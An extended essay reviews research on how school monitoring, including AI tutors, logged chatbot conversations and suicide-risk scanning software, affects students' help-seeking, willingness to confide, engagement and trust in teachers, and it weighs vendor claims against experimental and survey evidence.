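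Monitoring might help some students learn by keeping them off games and videos. In the 2021 survey, 72 percent of teachers agreed that it helps students focus on their schoolwork or return to it. That is an opinion, like the students' answers about their true thoughts, and nobody has measured whether students gain more from the extra attention than they lose by not asking questions.

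## Asking for help while being observed

A student who avoids asking for help may fail a course or stay in danger. Monitoring could make asking harder, because other people can see from a recorded question what she doesn't understand or what is troubling her. It could also bring help to students who would never have asked. Older experiments suggest that people seek help more readily in private. No experiment seems to have tested whether school monitoring changes how often students ask for help.

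### Asking to learn, asking for the answer and not asking

In the 1980s, the psychologist Sharon Nelson-Le Gall distinguished between asking for help in order to learn, which researchers call instrumental help-seeking, and asking someone else to do the work, which they call executive help-seeking. A student who asks why a minus sign has disappeared from an equation wants to solve the next one herself, whereas one who asks for the value of x may only want to finish. Help avoidance means not seeking help that one needs and could get, so it doesn't include students who solve the problem alone or whose teacher never has time for them.

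The number of questions a student asks is a poor measure of how much help she needs. Karabenick and Knapp found in 1988 that the students who struggled most were less likely to seek help than those who struggled moderately. They suggested embarrassment and low self-worth as possible reasons. Aleven and colleagues later described students using tutoring software, some of whom ignored hints they needed while others clicked straight through to the answer.

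Tutoring software can penalise students for asking for help. Programs that estimate which skills a student has mastered often treat a request for a hint as a wrong answer. Suppose a program estimates a 60 percent chance that a student has mastered a skill. It assumes that students who have mastered the skill get a step wrong 10 percent of the time, and that students who haven't get it wrong 80 percent of the time. After a wrong answer, the estimate falls to (0.6 × 0.1) ÷ (0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0.8), or about 16 percent. If a hint counts as a wrong answer, a careful student who only wanted to check a detail gets the same low estimate, and probably extra exercises, so she may not ask next time. Dropping the penalty would protect her, but it would also make it easier for students to collect answers without learning.

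Students who are being observed have different reasons not to ask for help, depending on the kind of help they want. A student who wants an explanation may worry about looking ignorant, while one who just wants the answer may worry about looking like a cheat. A student with a personal problem may fear that the school will tell her parents or call the police. If monitoring only discourages students from asking for answers, they may learn more, so a fall in the number of questions isn't necessarily harmful.

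### Privacy and the fear of looking ignorant

Shapiro (1978), in *Help Seeking*, tested how privacy affects whether people seek help. Participants judged how neurotic other people were and received false feedback that they were doing badly. They could consult a set of guidelines for help. Shapiro separately varied whether their performance was public and whether their use of the guidelines was public. People were most likely to seek help when their performance was public but their use of the guidelines was private. They apparently wanted to do well in front of others without appearing to need help. A dashboard that shows a teacher both scores and hint requests removes that privacy.

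In a 1988 experiment, Karabenick and Knapp had participants seek help from either a person or a computer. They concluded that the privacy of a computer can increase help-seeking when failure is likely. Similarly, *The Effects of Generative AI on Computing Students' Help-Seeking Preferences* (2024) found that having AI tools available eased some students' fears of seeming less knowledgeable or being a burden, though they still valued human help and company.

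Asking a computer for help in 1988 was private because nobody else learned of the request. A chatbot on a school account may keep a log that a teacher can open, in which case the request is hidden only from classmates. Whether this discourages students from asking presumably depends on whether they know about the log and what they think the teacher will do with it.

### Chat logs that teachers can see

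Teachers have good reasons to want these records. In *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026), a study of how teachers set up educational chatbots, one teacher wanted to see "who's struggling" and which step of a worksheet students had reached. A dashboard might reveal struggling students who never raise their hands. The teachers also worried about excessive monitoring and having more information than they could handle.

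Software that tracks students' work can also help them ask better questions. *HelpCoach* (2026) describes a system that follows a student's code and the wording of her questions, then suggests how to make a vague question more specific. In a study with 40 participants, it improved their questions and how much they remembered. The benefit came from the suggestions, though, and the study doesn't show how participants would have behaved if a teacher had also been reading their code and questions.

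Students seem to accept some records much more readily than others. In *Help Me, But Don't Track Me*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) surveyed 330 pupils at three Chinese secondary schools about AI tutors for mathematics and asked what information the tutors could use.

| Information | Pupils willing to let the tutor use it |
|---|---|
| Steps in solving a problem | 74.5% |
| Frequent types of mistake | 73.0% |
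| How long they stay stuck | 55.2% |
| Whether they are paying attention | 34.8% |
| None of these | 8.5% |

Most pupils would therefore show a tutor their mistakes, which is evidence against the idea that any record of ignorance frightens them. But the question was about software using the information, and a pupil who is happy for a program to record that she can't divide fractions may not want her teacher to know.

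When stuck, 66 percent of the same pupils said they preferred hints that would let them keep thinking, and only 3 percent wanted the correct answer. Kobler and colleagues analysed logs of university students' conversations with AI tutors and found that the students mainly sought answers in two thirds of them. The groups differ in age and country, which may explain some of the gap. The pupils also received the survey through their teachers, so they may have described the students they would like to be.

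Ma, Ren and colleagues (2026) tried a compromise for programming courses in *Designing a Meta-Reflective Dashboard for Instructor Insight into Student-AI Interactions*. Their prototype gives the instructor a summary of each student's chat and any warning signs, such as relying too much on direct answers, but not the chat itself. Eight students tried it and rated their comfort with what it showed at 4.25 out of 5 on average. One still wanted to hide how many questions they had asked, in case instructors thought it was too many. The prototype shows the number of recorded sessions beside each student's name and the number of messages in each session, so an instructor could draw that conclusion.

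Another student warned that using the summaries as evidence of plagiarism could make students less willing to use AI tools. Instructors had different wishes, and one asked for the option to read the details of chats by students at risk. If a school grants that option, it can no longer promise students that their chats are private. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't observe whether the dashboard discouraged anyone from asking for help. The prototype used old chats under pseudonyms, so the students who tried it gave opinions about monitoring without having to ask questions while being monitored.

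*Do Hackers Dream of Electric Teachers?* (2026) analyses 142,526 queries that cybersecurity students sent to an AI tutor, so students can ask many questions even when the questions are recorded. Of the students surveyed, 57.3 percent stopped using the tutor or used it less during the semester. They may have found it unhelpful, since a majority rated it worse than human teaching assistants on every quality measured. The study had no similar class whose questions went unrecorded, so the effect of recording is unknown.

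An experiment on how being observed affects students' requests for help would be fairly simple. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students had one session with a supposed human tutor and one with a supposed AI tutor. A single researcher secretly played both parts, so the help stayed much the same while students' beliefs about their tutor changed. A study of monitoring could likewise give everyone the same tutor and tell a random half that their teacher would read the conversation. It would need to count requests for explanations and requests for answers separately, then test what the students had learned.

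Fear of AI-text detectors might keep students away from help that their teachers allow, though the evidence for this is anecdotal. Some of the undergraduates who spoke to Bloomberg were afraid to use grammar checkers, and a student might also avoid a writing tutor whose suggestions could change her style. In Tran and colleagues' survey, half of the programming students said that a process tracker deterred them from getting unauthorised help, but we can't infer from this whether they also gave up permitted help.

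### Why 38 percent prefer AI to a teacher

Laird and colleagues found that 38 percent of American high school students would rather turn to AI than to a teacher when they are confused. The share was 25 percent among students who reported few or no uses of AI in their classes, 38 percent among those who reported some and 52 percent among those who reported many.

The question didn't mention monitoring, so this result doesn't show that students are hiding from observation. The published results also don't compare monitored students with others, and the comparison group would be small because most students report being monitored. Students may turn to a chatbot because it is available at midnight and they don't have to share it with 29 classmates. Those who use AI often in class may also have become better at using it, or their teachers may have less time for them. A student who uses the chatbot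 through her school account may even be choosing the more closely monitored kind of help.

The 38 percent figure also depends on the options offered. Pupils in Li and colleagues' study could say that either a human or an AI tutor would be acceptable, and 54 percent did. Another 42 percent preferred a human, and fewer than 4 percent preferred AI.

### Monitoring for suicide risk

A school may not want to wait for a student with personal problems to ask for help. Ayer and colleagues at RAND, an American research organisation, examined software that scans students' activity for signs of suicide risk. They published their study as a report in December 2023 and then as a journal article, *Artificial Intelligence-Based Student Activity Monitoring for Suicide Risk* (2024).

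The main benefit the researchers found was identifying students in crisis. According to K-12 Dive, school staff and health care providers described cases in which the software had identified a student at imminent risk whom the school's other programmes would have missed. In Time, researchers on the study write that a superintendent told them much the same. Since the students who struggle most with schoolwork are often reluctant to ask for help, it is plausible that some students in a crisis are too.

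The researchers also heard about harms in their interviews with dozens of school staff, parents and others. One teacher said a school had suspended a student with a mental health problem instead of arranging for the student to see a counsellor. Many schools automatically sent alerts to the police at weekends and on holidays, when no staff were available to read them. Police may be the quickest way to reach a child in danger, but the essay warns that these encounters can turn violent, especially for young people of colour. It also mentions reports that the software disproportionately flags searches by LGBTQ+ students, which can out them to the school. In many districts, families who refused monitoring had to supply their own computer.

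These interviews show that both rescues and harmful responses happen, but not how often. According to the essay, no study had followed up flagged students to see whether they had been at risk, or examined how many students in danger the software missed, and nobody had documented whether flagged students then received care. The Independent reports that RAND found only "scant evidence" of either benefits or risks. It also quotes Benjamin Boudreaux, who co-wrote the report, as saying that more alerts won't improve suicide prevention in a school without enough counsellors.

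### The companies' counts of lives saved

The companies offer much more definite numbers. Gaggle, whose employees review flagged material before alerting a school, says in its *2025 Student Safety Report* (2025) that it helped save 1,088 lives in the 2024–25 school year. The report doesn't explain how Gaggle arrived at that number. A Gaggle spokeswoman explained the basis of an earlier figure to Herold, who reported it in *Privacy Group Cautions Schools on Technology That Flags Children at Risk* (2021). GoGuardian makes similar claims for its product Beacon in a press release (GoGuardian, 2025).

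| Claim | What the company counted |
|---|---|
| Gaggle: 1,408 lives saved in one year | Reports from school districts, or flagged content with a "clear and definitive" suicide plan |
| GoGuardian: 18,623 students kept from physical harm | Students at risk of harm about whom Beacon alerted schools from March 2020 to July 2024 |

A student who writes down a plan needs help urgently, but many such students would survive without an alert. The number of lives saved is the number of students flagged multiplied by how much the alerts reduce their risk of dying. If 1,000 students wrote plans and alerts cut their risk of dying from 3 percent to 1 percent (invented figures), the software would have saved 20 lives. That would be a great achievement, but a company that counted plans would report 1,000. In its footnote, GoGuardian counts alerts about students without checking whether any harm would have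 followed.

Individual cases are more persuasive, but they also don't show what would have happened without the alert. A letter from Gaggle (2021) to US senators quotes a superintendent whose staff contacted the family of a seven-year-old after an alert about self-harm. She says Gaggle has saved lives, but about this child she asks, "who knows what might have happened?"

*A National Evaluation of GoGuardian Beacon and Youth Suicide Trends* compares suicide rates between 2018 and 2022 in 65 American counties with sustained Beacon use and 1,236 without. The rates were similar before the pandemic. GoGuardian cites what appears to be the same research for its claim that youth suicide rates were 26 percent lower in Beacon counties in 2021 and 2022. The study uses difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in the other counties from the change in the Beacon counties to remove any trend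 they shared. But counties that kept paying for Beacon may also have hired counsellors or recovered from the pandemic sooner. Few young people die by suicide in any single county, so chance can also change the rates considerably.

This is better evidence than a count of alerts, but it can't show that the alerts prevented the deaths. *Association of Online Risk Factors With Subsequent Youth Suicide-Related Behaviors* uses data from another company, Bark, to link earlier signs of trouble online to later severe alerts. Because the outcome is another Bark alert, the study can't establish even whether the software correctly identifies children in danger.

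### What children choose to tell

Monitoring may also affect what students tell adults directly. The best-known research on this concerns parents. Psychologists used to measure how closely parents monitored their teenagers by asking how much the parents knew about their children's friends, whereabouts and activities. In a 2000 study of 703 fourteen-year-olds in Sweden and their parents, the psychologists Håkan Stattin and Margaret Kerr found that this knowledge came mainly from what the children chose to tell their parents, and less from the parents' questions or rules. So a parent might have known a lot because their child talked to them, rather than because they kept close watch.

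If school staff learn most of what they know from students themselves, monitoring may reduce what they learn by making students afraid to talk. Suppose 100 students in a district are in a crisis and 40 of them would normally tell an adult. Software finds 20 of the other 60, bringing the total the district knows about to 60. But if fear of the software makes 10 of the 40 keep quiet and stay off school devices, the total is only 50. The software company would still report that it had found 20 students whom nobody knew about, because the 10 who stopped talking don't appear in its records. If 20 stopped talking, the total would be 40, the same as without the software.

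We can't tell from Stattin and Kerr's findings how many monitored students would stop confiding in school staff. They found associations within families, and teenagers with little to hide may have talked more. The study also predates monitoring software in schools. A student may confide in a counsellor she likes even if her laptop is monitored, or may feel relieved that someone noticed. There seems to be no causal study of whether monitoring makes students less likely to confide in school staff.

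The closest evidence is about students' opinions. In *Implementation Determinants and Outcomes of a Technology-Enabled Service Targeting Suicide Risk*, high school students and staff considered a system that looked for suicide risk in social media data. They saw advantages over the school's existing programme, but were less enthusiastic because of how the system handled private messages. According to The Independent, supporters of monitoring respond that school computers aren't the right place for private feelings. That advice is reasonable for a student who has a phone, but less so for one whose only computer belongs to the school.

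### Confiding in a machine

People may reveal more to a machine than to a person, so students might tell software about problems they would not tell a counsellor. In a 2014 study by Gale Lucas and colleagues, adults answered questions about their health from an animated interviewer. Some believed a computer controlled the interviewer, and others believed a person did. Those who believed it was a computer reported less fear of revealing things about themselves and less concern with making a good impression, and they showed sadness more openly.

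Gaggle similarly says that students "often type what they won't say aloud". Secondary students in *Exploring Student Perceptions of Generative AI Therapists and Their Benefits and Challenges* liked the idea that an AI wouldn't judge them, but worried that it might say the wrong thing and make matters worse. In the survey by Laird and colleagues, 42 percent of students said that they or a friend had used AI for mental health support in the past school year. The share who had done so themselves is presumably lower.

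The participants who opened up in Lucas and colleagues' study did so because they thought no person was involved. A student who knows that staff may read her chat is closer to the participants who thought a person was operating the system, even if software reads the chat first. The study therefore supports offering students a private chatbot, but gives much less reason to expect that they would confide in a monitored one.

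Students may forget that they are being monitored. Other experiments with adults have found that how much private information people reveal depends partly on cues that have little to do with the actual risk. These cues mattered less once people had been prompted to think about privacy. Students might therefore confide in a friendly chatbot until they hear that the school called someone's parents.

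### Schools that monitor AI chats

Schools can already read some of these conversations. In summer 2025, GoGuardian extended its self-harm alerts to chatbots, including ChatGPT and Gemini. Among students who chat with AI for personal reasons, 31 percent told Laird and colleagues that they do so on a device, tool or software their school provides.

The largest set of figures comes from Securly, another company that sells monitoring. *Real-Time Data Shows Exactly How Students Use AI on School Technology* (Klein, 2026) reports Securly's analysis of nearly 1.2 million interactions between students and AI in more than 1,300 districts from December 2025 to February 2026. About 80 percent of the interactions followed the district's rules. Where a district had set limits, the software steered the AI away from forbidden requests, and 95 percent of the requests it deflected were attempts to get schoolwork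 done. Most of these requests were therefore executive help-seeking, at least as the districts' rules defined it.

Securly flagged 2 percent of the interactions, more than 24,000, as potentially unsafe, compared with 0.4 percent of students' web searches. Students may well tell a chatbot things that they wouldn't type into a search engine. But Securly's chief executive said it was too early to explain the gap, and noted that the company had spent years refining its system for searches while its work on chats was new. If the 0.4 percent were correct and chats were no more dangerous than searches, four in five of the flags on chats would be false positives. The figures cover only Securly's customers and include no comparison with unmonitored chats, which might show what students held back.

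One flag concerned a student who had asked an AI to help write an email telling their mother about suicidal thoughts. Securly revealed the student's identity to the district. This may have brought help sooner, and few people would want a school to ignore such a message. But the student was already seeking help and had chosen whom to tell. Because of the alert, district officials might have known before the mother did.

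*The Alongside Digital Wellness Program for Youth* describes Alongside, a school chatbot that asks students whether it has understood them correctly when its software detects a possible risk. If the student says no, a member of Alongside's clinical team checks the chat within 24 hours. If the student confirms a severe problem, the chatbot suggests a hotline and helps write a safety plan, while the system notifies school staff. Unlike silent scanning, this lets students correct a misunderstanding before the school hears about it. But they still can't confide a serious danger without the school finding out, and students who have learned this may answer no when the chatbot asks.

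## Loss of interest and withdrawal from monitored learning

Disengagement means a fall in interest, effort or voluntary participation. A student can keep handing in homework and facing the webcam long after losing interest in the subject. In small experiments since the 1970s, people usually chose to do less of an enjoyable task after someone had watched them do it. It is much less clear whether years of monitoring at school have the same effect, and in one careful study, requiring students to attend class raised their exam scores.

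### Four forms of disengagement

Students who lose interest would do less of the work if it were optional. Students who reduce their effort still do the work, but read faster or check less. Minimum compliance means doing only what the system counts, such as watching the ten minutes of video that earn an attendance mark. Students may also leave or avoid the monitored activity by dropping the course, refusing to use the webcam or working where the software can't monitor them.

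Loss of interest and withdrawal from monitored learning can occur separately. A pupil who likes history as much as ever may borrow a printed book because she dislikes the reading app tracking her. The app's log would wrongly show her losing interest. Her classmate may work harder because of a dashboard but come to hate the subject, and the log would record this as a success.

Students who game the system redirect their effort towards the score, while disengaged students make less effort. A student who leaves a video playing in an empty room is gaming the attendance mark, and one who watches the required ten minutes and stops is complying minimally. Disengagement also differs from self-censorship, in which a student holds back something she would like to say. A disengaged student has nothing she wants to say, but both are silent in an online discussion, so they look the same in a log.

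A pupil who faces the board only to satisfy an attention camera is gaming her score, but she has not necessarily disengaged. She has disengaged if she used to follow the lesson and now thinks facing the board is enough, but she is no less engaged than before if she used to stare out of the window. The camera records the same thing in both cases. The teacher would learn more from the pupil's answer to a surprise question about the lesson, provided the teacher also knew how the pupil would have answered before the camera arrived.

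### Control and feedback

The best-known explanation of how oversight could weaken interest is self-determination theory, developed by the psychologists Edward Deci and Richard Ryan. It concerns intrinsic motivation, which means doing something because it is interesting rather than for a reward or out of fear. According to the theory, people need to feel that their actions are their own. When something pressures them towards a particular result, they start to feel that they are acting for someone else, and they have less reason to continue once the pressure stops.

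In *The Support of Autonomy and the Control of Behavior*, Deci and Ryan (1987) argue that the effect of an event depends on the meaning people give it. One student may see a progress chart as help, while another sees it as a sign that someone is checking up on her. Positive feedback can increase people's interest because they like to feel competent, but in the studies Deci and Ryan review, it did so only when people felt they were acting by choice. Expecting to be evaluated lowered people's interest even when the evaluations were positive.

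Deci and Ryan use an event's effect on intrinsic motivation as one criterion for calling it controlling. By that criterion alone, the claim that controlling oversight weakens interest is true by definition. To test the claim, researchers have to find out separately how people understand the oversight, or tell different people different things about its purpose.

Attribution theory offers a rival explanation, that people infer their own motives partly from what they do and the conditions they do it in. A child who solves puzzles alone may conclude that she likes them, but if she solves them in front of a camera, she may conclude that she did it because of the camera. On this account, she can reach that conclusion without feeling any pressure, as long as she notices a plausible outside reason for what she did.

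Both theories apply to activities that people already enjoy. A pupil who hates long division has no interest in it to lose, so monitoring her may do little harm. The risk is greater in a creative writing class or an optional coding club.

### Puzzles, toys and cameras

Mark Lepper and David Greene published the founding experiment in 1975. They gave puzzles individually to 80 children aged four and five. They told some that someone would occasionally watch them through a television camera in plain view. For the others, the camera pointed away. Separately, they told some children in advance that they could earn a chance to play with very attractive toys, while others received this reward as a surprise.

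Two weeks later, the researchers discreetly measured the children's interest in the puzzles in their ordinary classrooms. Children who had been watched showed less interest than the others, and so did those who had expected a reward. *Effects of Surveillance on Intrinsic Motivation*, Rajala's 1976 master's thesis, found that the amount of watching made no difference. Children watched by camera during one puzzle out of six lost interest, as did those watched during four. If this holds more widely, schools can't avoid the problem by monitoring only occasionally.

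Rajala doubted that such young children understood what the camera was for. This is the more serious of his two objections, because a large machine aimed at a four-year-old might have put her off for reasons unrelated to being watched. He also pointed out that other children might have taken the puzzles, leaving some of the watched children no chance to play with them. That objection is weak if Lepper and Greene assigned children to the groups at random, since the problem should then affect all the groups about equally.

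Rajala therefore ran his own test with adults. He asked 68 male undergraduates to build models from a construction toy for 20 minutes. He sat beside some of them with a stopwatch and took notes, and he left the room for others. A third group worked in front of a dummy camera with a red light, and a fourth had a camera in the room that was switched off and faced the wall. He then took the models away, supposedly to score them, and left each man alone with the spare pieces for ten minutes. He used a camera hidden in the ceiling to time how long the men went on playing.

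| Minutes of play out of ten | Watched | Not watched |
|---|---|---|
| Person | 2.5 | 5.4 |
| Camera | 3.0 | 5.4 |

The men who had been watched played for about half as long as the others. The difference is roughly 0.85 standard deviations, which is large for a psychology experiment. Whether a person or a camera had watched them made no detectable difference. All the men expected Rajala to score their models, so fear of a score can't easily explain the gap. This helps separate the effect of monitoring from the effect of scoring, which often occur together in schools.

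The effect of being watched appeared only in what the men did once they were free to stop. During the task, watched men built 11.8 models on average, compared with 10.5 in the other groups, a difference that could be chance. A school that looked only at output would have seen no problem. Rajala also found no significant difference between the groups in how many men rated the task positively for interest and enjoyment.

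The shorter play has other possible explanations. The watched men may have felt self-conscious about playing with a child's toy in a room where someone had just observed them, even though Rajala had left the room or unplugged the camera. He also timed the play himself and knew which group each man was in, so his expectations could have influenced the measurements.

Other researchers found similar effects. Deci and Ryan cite two experiments in which college students became less interested when observed, one using a video camera and the other a person in the room. Ryan helped run the camera experiment, so it isn't an independent check on the theory, but the results agree across children and adults, and across human and mechanical observers.

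In 1993, Michael Enzle and Sharon Anderson reported experiments that varied what people believed about a watcher's intentions. Interest fell when people thought the watcher meant to control them, for instance by checking that they followed the rules, but not when the watcher seemed merely curious. Self-determination theory predicts this result, and attribution theory can also explain it, since a curious onlooker gives people less of a reason to work. On either theory, a teacher who opens a pupil's draft to see how the story is going should do less harm than software that opens it to look for cheating.

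Most school monitoring exists to check behaviour, which is the kind of monitoring Enzle and Anderson found harmful. But the experiments measured what people did with toys and puzzles after a single short session, while pupils spend years on work that many of them would never choose. Pupils may get used to the monitoring, or small losses of interest may add up, and a 20-minute study can't show which.

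### Watching and scoring compared

In *Social Influences on Creativity* (1984), Amabile varied watching and scoring separately. Forty women at Brandeis University each made a paper collage on the theme of silliness. Half believed that people could see them through a one-way mirror, while a curtain covered the mirror for the rest. Half the women in each group expected art students to evaluate the collage. Ten artists who didn't know which conditions each woman had worked under later rated the collages for creativity. These are the average ratings on a 40-point scale.

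| | Not watched | Watched |
|---|---|---|
| No evaluation expected | 24.3 | 20.6 |
| Evaluation expected | 19.2 | 17.4 |

Expecting an evaluation lowered creativity by about 4 points on average, a statistically significant difference. Being watched lowered it by a little under 3 points, which could be chance. Neither significantly affected how interesting the women said the task was. This doesn't contradict Rajala's result, since the men in his study also rated the task similarly and differed only in how they spent their free time, which Amabile didn't measure.

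Amabile told some of the women that the people behind the mirror were only waiting for an experiment on vision, but these women still worried more about evaluation than the women behind the curtain did. Students may likewise feel evaluated when a camera records them, even if their school promises never to grade the recordings.

Teachers may also pass pressure on to pupils. In an experiment by Flink, Boggiano and Barrett (1990), pupils did worse on later tests only when their teachers were under pressure and used controlling strategies. Although the experiment wasn't about surveillance, it suggests that a dashboard could harm pupils who never see it, if a head teacher uses it to press staff for better numbers and teachers respond by giving pupils more orders and fewer choices.

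### High schools with heavy security

The experiments on toys can't show whether monitoring affects school results, and the evidence from real schools has a different weakness. Johnson and Jabbari's *Infrastructure of social control* (2022) is the source of the lower mathematics scores and college attendance that BestColleges described at high-surveillance American schools. Both findings extend to students who were never suspended.

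Slides in Johnson's *Future of Methods and Measures in the Field of Education Research* describe a working version of the study, in which the measure of "surveillance" covered cameras and metal detectors, but also drug tests, sniffer dogs, uniforms, clear book bags, identity badges and a ban on leaving the campus for lunch. The measure therefore had little to do with software, and a school could rank high mainly because of its dress code and searches. The data came from a federal survey that began in 2002, long before schools began scanning pupils' laptops, according to the American Educational Research Association's *Study Snapshot* (2021).

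In the slides, students at schools in the highest third scored 1.52 points (about 0.15 standard deviations) lower in grade 12 mathematics than those in the lowest third, after adjustments. Their odds of attending college were 0.82 times as high, equivalent to a chance of about 54 percent for a student who would otherwise have had the sample average of 59 percent.

The comparison is confounded because the schools or their students differed in other ways that also affect results. Students at high-surveillance schools were more likely to be poor, to come from a single-parent home and to have repeated a grade, AERA reports. Black students made up 24 percent of students at high-surveillance schools and 6 percent at the others.

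Johnson and Jabbari dealt with this partly by weighting the students. They estimated each student's probability, p, of attending a high-surveillance school from characteristics such as family income, race and neighbourhood. They gave students who attended one a weight of 1/p, and those who didn't a weight of 1/(1 − p). For example, a student who had an 80 percent chance of attending a high-surveillance school but went to a low-surveillance one gets a weight of 1/0.2 = 5, because she stands in for the many similar students who went to the other kind. After weighting, Black students made up 14 percent of one group and 12 percent of the other.

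This makes the groups alike on characteristics the survey recorded, but it can't balance those it missed. A school may install metal detectors after a stabbing, and the stabbing may also drive away good teachers and frighten students out of studying. Adjusting further for school disorder, students' behaviour and other factors reduced the mathematics gap from 2.50 points to 1.52, and better records might have reduced it more. But if strict surveillance itself makes students behave worse, adjusting for their behaviour removes part of the effect the study was trying to measure.

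The slides also show the college result after adjusting for suspensions and mathematics scores. An odds ratio of 1 means no difference between the two kinds of school.

| Additional adjustment | Odds ratio for attending college |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 |
| In-school suspension | 0.84 |
| Grade 12 mathematics score | 0.93 |
| Both | 0.94 |

Only the first figure is statistically significant. According to AERA's release, suspensions partly explain the lower results, but the gap in college attendance barely changes when the analysis includes them. Lower mathematics scores account for more than half of that gap. Something other than suspension therefore seems to be holding these students back in mathematics. It could be loss of interest, but it could also be time lost to searches, fear of crime or weaker teaching. The slides report no measure of students' effort or interest in their lessons,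 so the study is only indirect evidence of disengagement.

### Proctored exams and blocked pages

Monitoring distracts some students from their work. For *Surveillance and Disability in Online Proctored Exams*, Kwapisz, Ackerman and colleagues (2025) interviewed 16 students with disabilities at American colleges who had official exam accommodations, such as extra time, and had recently taken a proctored online exam. Seven said they had trouble focusing because they felt anxious or were trying to control their movements. A student with ADHD, who makes repeated movements that are hard to suppress, tried to sit completely still and found that the effort made her anxiety worse.

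Two students described hurrying. One wanted to escape the feeling of being monitored as soon as possible. The other, who leans towards the screen and magnifies it to see, hoped that a shorter recording would contain fewer flags and give her instructor less to review. A proctor had once ended her test midway after too many flags. Students with extra time who rush for these reasons give up the accommodation that was supposed to make the exam fair. They are putting in less effort by the definitions above, but not because they care less.

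One student withdrew from part of the monitoring. She told her university's disability office that she couldn't concentrate because she kept thinking about the person watching, and the office let her take exams without video. Few others had that option. Another student had a panic attack during an exam but carried on because she wanted her doctorate. When a degree depends on the exam, students who hate the monitoring will mostly put up with it, so low dropout rates are weak evidence of how they feel.

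Most of the interview participants said that they would give up some privacy to prevent cheating, or understood why they had to. Some had got used to the monitoring, and two said they could forget about it. One preferred software that hides the proctor, because seeing a person stare at him would feel more invasive. Kwapisz and colleagues chose participants for their accommodations and exam experience and didn't interview students without disabilities, so the study shows how monitoring can interfere with an exam, but not how often it does or how much worse it is for disabled students. The study also concerns exams, which few students take out of interest. The programming students whose keystrokes Provena recorded were calmer, and most would have been happy to keep using it.

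Web filters can cause withdrawal more simply, by blocking material that students need. Laird, Dwyer and Grant-Chapman surveyed American high school students, parents and teachers for CDT in the summer of 2023 (*Off Task*, 2023). Nearly three in four students said that filtering or blocking software had made it harder to complete assignments, according to Prothero's *Monitoring or Blocking What Students Do Online Poses All Kinds of Problems* (2023). Half of the teachers at schools with filters agreed that students couldn't reach information that would help them learn or grow as people.

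A student who gives up on an assignment after the third blocked page is reacting to the blocking rather than to being watched. The survey doesn't show how many students gave up, since "harder" could mean two extra minutes of searching. *Smart technology in the classroom* (2020), a review by Garshi, Jakobsen and colleagues, reports that blocked sites cause frustration and disengagement from the material, which suggests that at least some students give up.

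### Tracking attention and attendance

In 2018, a high school in Hangzhou, in eastern China, installed classroom cameras that scanned pupils every 30 seconds and classified their expressions and behaviour. One pupil told the press that they no longer dared to nap or leaf through other books during dull lessons. The following year, a primary school in nearby Jinhua had pupils wear headbands that measured electrical activity in the brain, which software turned into an attention score for teachers and parents. Teachers told the Wall Street Journal that pupils had become more disciplined, while one boy said his parents punished him for low scores. The local authorities suspended the headbands after public criticism.

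The teachers may well have been right about discipline, and pupils who stay awake can learn something from a lesson they would have slept through. But we can't tell from remarks to reporters whether pupils learned more or only looked busier. The headband's score is also a doubtful measure of attention, because fidgeting and a loose sensor can disturb the signal. In self-determination theory's terms, sending the score to parents who punish a bad one makes it about as controlling as possible. It might be informative if only the pupil saw it and could use it to notice when their mind wandered.

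Garshi and colleagues hypothesised that wearable devices are associated with lower school performance among young children. They read 99 articles in detail, on wearables and related subjects, found both good and bad effects, and concluded that they couldn't say whether the technology lowers performance. They also cite research in which intelligent tutoring systems greatly improved students' performance and motivation. These systems record almost everything a student does in them, so close monitoring evidently doesn't have to put students off when it helps them with the next problem. But the recording itself may not help, and students might like a tutor that kept no records just as much if it could still adapt to them.

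Observation can also improve performance while it lasts. Rajala summarises decades of experiments in which an audience helped people do tasks they had already mastered but made it harder to learn new ones. If software has the same effect as a human audience, a monitored pupil might practise her times tables faster but struggle more in her first lesson on fractions. A teacher could then reasonably use a monitoring dashboard during practice and switch it off for new material.

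The best evidence that checking on students can help them comes from attendance. In a study published in 2010, Carlos Dobkin, Ricard Gil and Justin Marion made attendance compulsory in three large economics classes, but only for students who had scored below the median on the midterm. Students just below the median were nearly identical to those just above it, so any later difference was probably due to the rule. Those just below it attended 36 percentage points more of the remaining classes. The researchers estimated that each 10-point rise in a student's overall attendance raised the final exam score by 0.17 standard deviations, without lowering grades in other courses.

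Under self-determination theory, this rule would count as controlling, yet the students learned more. This is consistent with the theory, which predicts less interest rather than less learning in the short run. A student who attends only because she has to can still learn the material, much as the watched men in Rajala's study built as many models as the others. To find out whether the rule also reduced these students' interest, researchers would have needed to compare how many on each side of the median chose to take another economics course when it wasn't required.

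## Trust in teachers and schools

Mandatory lecture attendance can raise exam scores, but students may resent the university for not trusting them to decide whether to go. Monitoring could also damage trust without affecting marks. There is little direct evidence on this. Most surveys ask students how comfortable they are with monitoring, and the experiments that do measure trust use money games between strangers.

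### Three grounds for trust

In a 1995 article, the management researchers Roger Mayer, James Davis and David Schoorman gave the best-known definition of trust: a willingness to be vulnerable to another party because one expects it to do something important, "irrespective of the ability to monitor or control that other party". A student trusts her teacher in this sense when she admits that she hasn't understood the last three lessons, or hands in an odd essay and relies on him to mark it fairly. A school has little need for this kind of trust in its exam candidates if it watches all of them throughout the exam.

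Mayer and colleagues named three grounds for trusting someone. Ability is competence at the task, benevolence is wanting to do good to the person who trusts, and integrity is keeping to principles that person finds acceptable, such as honesty and fairness. A student may find her school strong on one ground and weak on another, for instance if she thinks its staff mean well but are incompetent with software.

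Visible mistakes in monitoring make a school look less competent. A student who is flagged for an essay she wrote herself learns that her teacher may not be able to tell her work from a machine's. When the flagged conduct is rare, most flags can be wrong even if the software rarely makes mistakes. Missed dangers also make a school look less competent. *Attitudes Toward School-Based Surveillance*, a survey article discussed below, gives the example of Uvalde, Texas, where a gunman killed 21 people at a primary school in 2022. The district had hired a company to scan students' social media, but the company covered only public posts, and the gunman had communicated privately.

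Staff may also lack the training to use these systems well. In its 2022 research, CDT found that teachers generally had to respond to monitoring alerts, but few had learned how to do so privately and securely. According to GovTech's *AI Use in Schools Growing, but District Policies Haven't Caught Up* (2026), 85 percent of American teachers used AI in the 2024–25 school year, but only about half had received any training or information about it from their school.

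Monitoring everyone can make a school seem less benevolent, because pupils who have never broken a rule get the same scrutiny as those who have. A pupil may accept this as a routine precaution, like a locked door, or may conclude that her teachers expect the worst of her.

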